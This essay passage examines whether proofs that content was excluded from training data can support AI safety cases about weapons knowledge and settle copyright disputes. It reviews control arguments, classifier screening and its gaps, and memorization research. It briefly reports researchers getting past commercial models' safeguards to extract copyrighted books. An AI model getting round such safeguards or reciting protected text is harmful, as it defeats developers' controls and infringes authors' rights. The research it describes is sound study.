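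For gpt-oss, OpenAI's advisory group based its conclusion on the worst-case tests, not on the filtering of the pretraining data. An exclusion proof would have let outsiders check the filtering, but it would have had little effect on that conclusion.

### Closed models with monitoring

A company that keeps its weights private can rely mainly on a control argument, because it can screen prompts and answers, limit searches and withdraw the model if it discovers a problem. Excluding hazardous material from the training data is then a second layer of protection in case the screening fails.

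Screening can fail for ordinary reasons, such as not being applied to every conversation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in an August 2026 report. A model that lacked the hazardous knowledge would have lacked it in those 133 million conversations even without the classifiers.

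The second layer, exclusion, helps only when it stops requests that the screening misses. Suppose the screening misses one dangerous request in 100, and a filtered model can answer half of the missed requests by finding a suitable document. Together, the two layers let through one dangerous request in 200, half as many as the screening alone. If the filtered model has no search tool and the user has no such documents, exclusion contributes far more. The safety case therefore has to specify which tools the model has, and the developer must revise it when adding one.

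### Models that developers already treat as capable

Some developers no longer claim that their most advanced models are unable to help people make known weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if people with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in producing chemical or biological weapons of a known kind. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached this threshold. In summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) does the same for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and for the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It relies on automated classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time.

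Anthropic describes this as a cautious assumption, and says in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. An exclusion proof could help reduce this uncertainty, but only if the developer had removed enough data to make the assumption unnecessary. Anthropic says that it trained Opus 5.5 on a mixture that includes online text, user data and synthetic data from other models, and that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The description does not specify which subjects, if any, the classifiers removed, so a proof that these methods had run would establish very little about the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

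Developers can still make inability arguments for the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 does not reach it, mainly because expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, misrepresented scientific literature by relying on abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise didn't notice. Removing more documents from the training data would not necessarily cause these failures of judgement and skill, and proving the removal would not show that the next model will share them.

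Some models' weaker results may already be linked to training choices. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes that model's being weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's "avoiding relevant training". This is a commentator's reading of the system card. If it is right, Anthropic's choice is a form of exclusion that outsiders cannot check.

Regulators currently receive declarations about training data. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Such a summary can show the public what kinds of sources a developer used, but it does not let a regulator test a claim that particular content was excluded. That test would require a commitment to the data and a record linking the data to the released weights.

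### Is filtering worth doing at the frontier?

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on what remained. The models kept their useful abilities but lost 33% of their advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities. This supports filtering as a way to reduce risk while preserving usefulness, but it is hard to make an inability argument for a model that keeps two-thirds of its advantage.

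Clymer and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering as models grow more powerful. They class it as a control argument, in which the developer keeps a model from knowing facts it would need to cause harm. The developer removes the facts by filtering or unlearning, checks regularly whether the model has relearned them, and resets it if so. They rate the argument's maximum strength as moderate and its scalability as strong. They rate tests for dangerous capabilities as strong evidence today but weak in scalability, because sufficiently capable models will have those capabilities.

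The high rating for scalability is based on the idea that some plans require specific facts, however capable the planner is. The example given is an attacker who needs to know a server's operating system, which a model could hardly infer because it is arbitrary. Facts about biology are easier to infer because they follow from regularities that other documents describe and experiments can rediscover. The argument should therefore scale much better for passwords, server configurations and unpublished results than for a scientific subject with a large public literature.

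Another objection, that filtering is either unnecessary or useless, is only partly right. If a developer's controls are good enough to stop an agent from finding and using dangerous documents, they should also stop the model from repeating dangerous facts from memory. If they aren't, the agent can get the facts from the documents. But real controls work most of the time and fail in particular places, as in the contractors' conversations, rather than always working or always failing, and a model without the knowledge is less dangerous in some of those places. Still, filtering cannot replace controls on a model with search tools, and the money might do more good if the developer spent it on better controls.

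Defenders of filtering can still argue, as O'Brien and colleagues do, that a person with a search tool doesn't need the model. This argument was more convincing when models were mainly chatbots. Experienced programmers could write their own code, yet they hand large projects to AI agents to save weeks of work. An agent might save as much time for somebody with hundreds of papers to read.

Filtering also hinders legitimate science. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines, and the published experiments that found little loss of general ability used small models and mostly examination-style questions. A leading developer sells its models to working biologists, who would notice gaps that such questions miss. The developer could train a filtered model for the general public, then train a copy further on the withheld material for registered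 scientists. The safety case for the public model could then include an exclusion proof, while the case for the scientists' copy would depend on controlling access. The developer would have to protect the copy's weights, since anyone who stole them would gain the withheld knowledge without having to retrain the public model.

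## What can exclusion proofs settle in a copyright dispute?

Copyright owners need less from a training-data filter than people worried about weapons do. American copyright law protects the original expression in a work, such as the wording of Ilona Varga's biography, but leaves ideas, methods and discoveries free for anyone to use. Model output stating that she was born in Szeged does not infringe copyright, whichever document the fact came from. If a developer deletes the biography but keeps the schoolfriend's memoir and the trade directory, the model can still learn her birthplace, though the developer may have done everything the biographer could ask for.

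*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) uses three American cases to show how much copyright law leaves free to use. In *Baker v. Selden*, the Supreme Court let an author draw heavily on the charts and descriptions in another man's book about a bookkeeping system, because the system was a method. In *Nichols v. Universal*, a film studio could reuse the outline of a play in which the children of a Jewish and an Irish father marry and the quarrelling families make peace. In *Nash v. CBS*, the network could use a writer's theories about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger, and his evidence for them, because the court treated both as facts. By the same reasoning, copyright law allows a model to learn the plot of a novel and summarize it.

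The line between ideas and expression is blurred, especially for characters. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, prompted an image generator for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, and it produced an image of a man who looked like Indiana Jones, although the prompt didn't name him. Some courts find infringement when a character is iconic enough, even if the defendant copied no particular scene. A developer who removed the films from the training data would still have to find the posters, toys and fan drawings of the character.

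### Three questions about one model

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) separate three issues that lawsuits over language models raise. An exclusion proof bears on each differently.

| Question | What a sound exclusion proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work to train the model? | The listed file was not in the training data | Whether other copies were, and whether the developer downloaded the file before filtering it out |
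| Do the weights contain a copy? | Any copy in the weights did not come from the listed file | Whether the model memorized the text from other sources |
| Does an output infringe? | The output does not derive from the listed file through training | Whether it derives from another copy, the user's prompt or a search result |

Exclusion proofs bear most directly on the first question, but they don't fully settle it. A developer that crawls the web and then filters the pages has already copied the ones it removes. To search for near copies of a book, the developer also needs a copy of the book. Some lawsuits concern how developers obtained and stored books, particularly from "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, a use the law permits without the owner's consent,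 but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. A proof about the training data would not have covered that library.

Exclusion proofs are irrelevant when the developer admits training on the work, because the parties then argue about fair use. They matter when the developer denies training on it, or when a user obtains a suspiciously similar text and wants to know where it came from.

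### Why the source of a similarity matters

A work can closely resemble an earlier one without infringing it. In *Feist v. Rural*, the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Both poems are original, and each poet can own the copyright in their own. In patent law, by contrast, independent invention is not a defense to infringement.

The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant copied. Direct evidence, such as an admission, is rare, so courts accept indirect evidence that the defendant had access to the work (a reasonable opportunity to see it) and that the two works share features that coincidence or a common source would not explain. Cohen notes, citing the jury instructions of the federal courts in the western United States, that striking similarity alone can prove copying. The plaintiff must also show substantial similarity,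 meaning that the defendant took enough of the protected expression to matter.

Copying need not be deliberate to infringe copyright. A court found George Harrison liable because "My Sweet Lord" had the melody of an earlier hit, which he had subconsciously remembered. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann compare a model's weights to Harrison's memory, since both can produce a work through a process nobody can inspect. On this view, it doesn't help a developer to argue that the model was not meant to copy, but it could help a lot to prove that the model never had access to the work.

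Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also compare an exclusion proof to the evidence in *Selle v. Gibb*, where a songwriter accused the Bee Gees of copying the melody of "How Deep Is Your Love" and the group produced a tape of the session in which they composed it. They consider a developer who can document its training process as completely. They think this defence would sound airtight from a technical perspective, except that the developer would also have to show that the data contained no derivative of the work. That requires accounting for every document, whereas a plaintiff needs to find only one copy to prove copying.

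The plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so a developer can win without an exclusion proof if nobody finds a copy of the plaintiff's work in the training data. But if the model's output is similar enough to the work, a court may infer that the data contained it, even if neither side can find it there. Since developers collect text from nearly everywhere, a plaintiff can often argue that any published work could have been in the data. An exclusion proof would weaken that argument.

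In a lawsuit, however, the plaintiff may not need a proof. Cohen expects experts for each side to examine the training data and testify about it. An expert who can read the data can look for translations and quotations that a hash comparison would miss. The commitment and the training record may be more useful than the proof of absence, because they show that the data the developer hands over is the data it trained on.

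### Clean rooms and contaminated rooms

Companies that reverse-engineer a rival's product sometimes use a clean room to produce evidence of independent creation. One team studies the product and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the product, builds a compatible one from that description. The description conveys the product's ideas but not its expression, so the second team's version is an independent creation even if it closely resembles the original.

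A developer can put a model in a similar position by excluding a novel and keeping the encyclopedia entry that outlines its plot. This clean room is contaminated if the data also includes the novel's expression in another form. Elkin-Koren and colleagues illustrate this with Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, from which Andy Warhol made a series of portraits. If a developer excluded the photograph but trained an image generator on the portraits, the generator could still reproduce Goldsmith's expression. Its output could infringe her copyright even if the portraits were lawful.

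A novel's protected expression can reach a model through many texts besides the original edition. An exact-match check would miss a pirated edition with different page headers. A fan's story may repeat a scene with the novel's own dialogue, and dozens of reviews may each quote a different paragraph. A translation replaces every word, but the author's copyright covers translations too, and a model trained on the Hungarian version of an English novel might produce something substantially similar to the original when it writes in English. Music plaintiffs already rely on this kind of indirect access. They usually show that the defendant heard a recording, and don't have to show that the defendant saw the sheet music.

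Missed fragments are less of a problem for a copyright filter than for a filter that removes hazardous facts, because one sentence can state a whole fact, such as a birthplace, but contains very little of a novel. The United States Copyright Office holds that names, titles and slogans contain too little authorship for copyright. Courts also excuse the copying of trivial amounts, though not always if the fragment is the heart of the work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of "E.T. Phone Home". A copyright filter can therefore let through scattered short quotations, as long as they don't add up to a substantial part of the work.

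The deployed system can also obtain a protected text while answering, for example when a user pastes in a chapter or a search tool fetches one. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann suggest that detailed logs of prompts and retrieved content would show whether the text came from either source. A developer using an exclusion proof to defend an output would need such logs too.

### Books in the weights

To find out how much of a book a model can memorize, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% requires an average probability of about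 87% per token, which almost never happens with text the model hasn't memorized.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The table compares two novels in Books3, which Meta used to train both models. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the first named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | Share of the book in passages with a probability of at least 1% | At least 50% |
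|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A developer and an author can both cite accurate but very different figures for how much a model has memorized. Given the first few words of a *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 generated nearly the whole text, scoring 0.992 in a word-by-word comparison with the original, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, though, the model had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3.

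Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to such claims, since whether a model holds a copy has to be settled book by book. What an exclusion proof implies about a model's knowledge also depends on the book. Excluding *Sandman Slim* would have changed very little about what these models could recite, while thoroughly excluding *Harry Potter*, including its many copies and excerpts, would have changed a lot.

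A model can recite passages from a book it was not trained on if other sources quote them. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced text from only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations from other people that are widespread online, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest of the other models had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain much-quoted lines by Morrison herself. If a model recites one of those lines, its developer may still have a sound proof that the novel was excluded. Long stretches that nobody quotes would be much harder to explain, although a pirated copy elsewhere in the data could account for them.

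These models have public weights, whereas companies that sell access to a model add safeguards to stop it from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether the safeguards hold in four commercial systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered text from all four, ranging from part of a first chapter to nearly a whole novel. Two of the systems complied with plain requests, and the other two refused until the researchers worked around their safeguards. Most attempts on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. The study began with books that an open model was known to have memorized, so its results are a poor guide to how often an ordinary book can be recovered.

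### Do weights count as a copy?

Courts disagree about whether memorized text makes the model itself an infringing copy, and the answer affects how useful an exclusion proof is. In November 2025, a Munich court decided a suit that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court held that both the memorized text in the model and the model's output can be infringing copies. The case was under appeal in January 2026.

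Also in November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

If a court follows the Munich court's reasoning, a developer has to show that the weights hold no substantial part of the work, and an exclusion proof for one file can't do that. Lyrics are an especially hard case because many websites carry the same ones. The developer would need to prove that it excluded all of those pages, and also test the model.

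Ahmed and colleagues, writing in January 2026, count two American rulings on training language models, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Both found that training can be fair use, with limitations, and both judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. The rulings therefore don't settle what happens when a plaintiff has such evidence. According to Cooper and colleagues, American courts had so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative work (a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or film adaptation).

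Developers who publish their weights have the most at stake. If the weights are a copy of a book and fair use doesn't cover them, every download could count as distributing the book. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work, and a court could order the model's destruction. Cooper and colleagues also point out that a company may have a stronger fair use argument if it keeps the weights private and the model outputs nothing that infringes.

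### Near access-freeness

Excluding every copy of every protected work would leave a developer with much less data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a mathematical condition under which a developer could train on protected works and still limit the risk that the model outputs them. For each protected work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

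log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k.

No output can then be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from the safe model. Adding up all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

P(p copies C) ≤ 2^k · P(safe_C copies C).

The safe model was trained without C, so it should produce a long passage from C only by a very unlikely coincidence. If the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰ and k is 10, the chance that p produces such a passage is at most about 1 in 10¹⁷.

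Training a separate safe model for each protected work would be far too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues use two. They split the dataset so that each protected work falls into only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z.

Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is never larger than either probability, so p(y | x) is at most q₁(y | x)/Z and at most q₂(y | x)/Z. One of the two models has not seen C, so the condition holds for prompt x with k = log₂(1/Z).

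Suppose the first half contains Varga's biography and the second a novel, and that each model recites its own book half of the time.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from the biography | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passage from the novel | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Other text, on which the models agree | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Here Z is 0.5, so k is 1 bit, and the combined model recites neither book. The method depends on how the training data is split. If a website in the second half quotes the same passage of the biography, both models may learn it, and taking the minimum will preserve it. Vyas and colleagues extend the method to works that occur up to a known number of times, but the developer still has to find the copies to count them.

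Near access-freeness restricts only what the model outputs. Vyas and colleagues say that a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still meet the condition, so the method offers no defence in a court that treats the weights as a copy.

### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen proved that the condition does not prevent verbatim copying. His first proof uses the two-model method with an unusual training program that indexes its training works by their unprotected ideas. When a prompt matches the ideas of an indexed work, the model outputs that work verbatim.

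Suppose a user who has never read the biography asks for the life of a Hungarian chemist, in terms that match the index. The first model always outputs the biography. The second had no access to the biography and gives its exact text a probability of, say, 1 in 10⁵⁰. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output gives 10⁻⁵⁰ for the biography and 0 for everything else, because the first model never produces anything else. Dividing by the total, also 10⁻⁵⁰, gives the biography a probability of 100%. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but k is about 166 bits for this prompt, which makes the bound useless.

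His second proof covers models for which k is small for every prompt. Each answer can still leak a little of the training data. If k is 0.1, a model can correctly answer a prompt that stands for one bit of that data 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who asks a few thousand times and takes the majority answer almost certainly learns that bit, and can repeat this for each bit to recover the whole dataset.

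Nobody would train a model in either of these ways, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. He also reviews an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators, in which a short caption with no protected content produced an infringing picture 0.40% of the time. Keeping the closest match from repeated attempts raised the rate to 13.64%. The experimenters' program differed from the published algorithm, so Cohen treats the result as good evidence of a weakness rather than a proof.

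### A clean room for models

Cohen's own definition considers the person using the model as well as the model. He argues that no guarantee can protect somebody who pastes in a poem and asks for it back, and that the aim should be to protect users who do nothing to cause the copying. It takes several steps:

1. A map of dependencies records which works stem from which others in a sense that matters to copyright. A translation stems from the original, and every work stems from itself.
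2. Scrubbing a dataset of work c removes every item that stems from c. The clean room for c is a world in which the model trained on the scrubbed dataset.
3. A user is blameless at level β if, in the clean room for any protected work, the chance that the user produces something substantially similar to that work, or to any other work outside the room, is at most β.
4. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who is blameless at level β copies a protected work with the real model with probability at most κ.

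For a single work, the strongest exclusion proof would show that the real model already meets the clean-room condition. If nothing in the training data derives from Varga's biography, scrubbing would leave the data unchanged, and the user's risk of copying the biography would be at most β. But the proof would have to rule out derived texts as well as copies, and it is rarely clear from the texts whether one derives from another.

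Cohen's main theorem covers data that contains protected works. He calls a dataset golden if at most one item in it stems from any one protected work. The item can be the work itself or a parody of it, but the dataset can't contain both. Scrubbing a golden dataset removes at most one item, and differential privacy limits how much one item can change the model. With N protected works represented in the data, the chance of copying a particular one is at most e^ε·β + δ. Adding these up, and adding β for the works outside the dataset, gives

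κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ.

With ε = 5 and 200,000 protected works, the multiplier of β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen prints the looser values 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which don't follow from his formula.) Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can reach 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The smaller value might just be enough for the toast, but neither is enough for the novel. The last term also matters, since a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ adds up to 2 in 100,000 over 200,000 works.

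Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest. He thinks an expert could build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, enough for some fine-tuning, but calls building one for pretraining hopeless. The theorem also requires a privacy unit as large as a whole work. A 100,000-word novel would fill about 130 of VaultGemma's sequences, far more than the model's privacy guarantee can usefully cover. Neither the user nor anyone else can check whether the user was blameless.

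He still derives a practical proposal from the theorem. The developer would pay for an infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and otherwise the user would bear the risk. Experts could examine the data to determine how often the work appeared, and a commitment would stop a developer from deleting the extra copies after a complaint.

### Too strict and too lenient

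Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to using either near access-freeness or differential privacy as a legal test for infringement. Both limit a protected work's influence on a model, but copyright law often encourages that influence. Authors may use the ideas and facts in a work, quote a little of it, or parody it. A test that treats every influence as copying would forbid lawful outputs. It would also allow unlawful ones when a work's expression reaches the model through copies, adaptations or snippets.

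They also prove that changing the safe models doesn't easily fix the first problem. Suppose the safe model for a song has access to that song, so that it can produce a lawful parody. The condition compares p with every safe model. If the safe model for another song has never been influenced by the first song, the parody is very unlikely under that model, so the condition makes it very unlikely under p too. To allow the parody, every safe model would need access to the song, and it is then doubtful that any of them is safe.

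Cohen agrees that a formula can't reproduce the whole of copyright law, but he thinks nobody claimed it could. He looks instead for conditions that are sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition may rule out some lawful uses, but it fails if it allows infringement. This is why his theorem requires a golden dataset, which accounts for copies and derivatives.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness compares a model trained on a work with one that wasn't, as if a defendant could escape liability by showing that the same text would probably have appeared anyway. But copying from the plaintiff is infringement even if the defendant would otherwise have copied the same words from somebody else. Cohen agrees that this defence would fail. In his view, near access-freeness helps only by making similar outputs less likely, and its connection to the legal idea of access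 is misleading.

An exclusion proof doesn't face the same objection, because it concerns what happened, not what would have happened. A developer who proves that neither the work nor anything derived from it was in the data is claiming independent creation, which the law recognizes. The remaining objection is about evidence, since proving that a listed file was excluded doesn't prove that everything derived from it was excluded too.

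### Models trained only on open text

Some developers try to avoid the problem by using only text they have permission to use. In 2025, researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models of 7 billion weights on it. They reported that the models performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. A developer who commits to such a dataset can publish it in full, so anyone can search it for a translation or a long quotation instead of comparing hashes.

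Copyright still protects openly licensed works, and their licences often require users to credit the author. A model that reproduces such a text without credit may break the terms. Programmers have sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, claiming that their coding tools infringed the copyright in licensed code.

The licence label on a document can also be wrong, or fail to cover everything in the document. If someone uploads a novel they don't own under an open licence, a proof that every training document carries such a licence would still hold with that novel in the training data. Cohen points out that even licensed adaptations can lead a model to copy without permission, because an adaptation contains expression from the original. For example, CommonCanvas's training data includes photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the people who took them could license their own pictures but not Disney's character.

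Dates are easier to check than licences, at least in the United States, where copyright has expired in works published before 1931. The pretraining data for talkie contains only text from before that year, so it would be out of copyright there if the recorded dates are correct. In most other countries, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A book published in 1929 by an English writer who died in 1960 is in the public domain in the United States but stays in copyright in the United Kingdom until the end of 2030.
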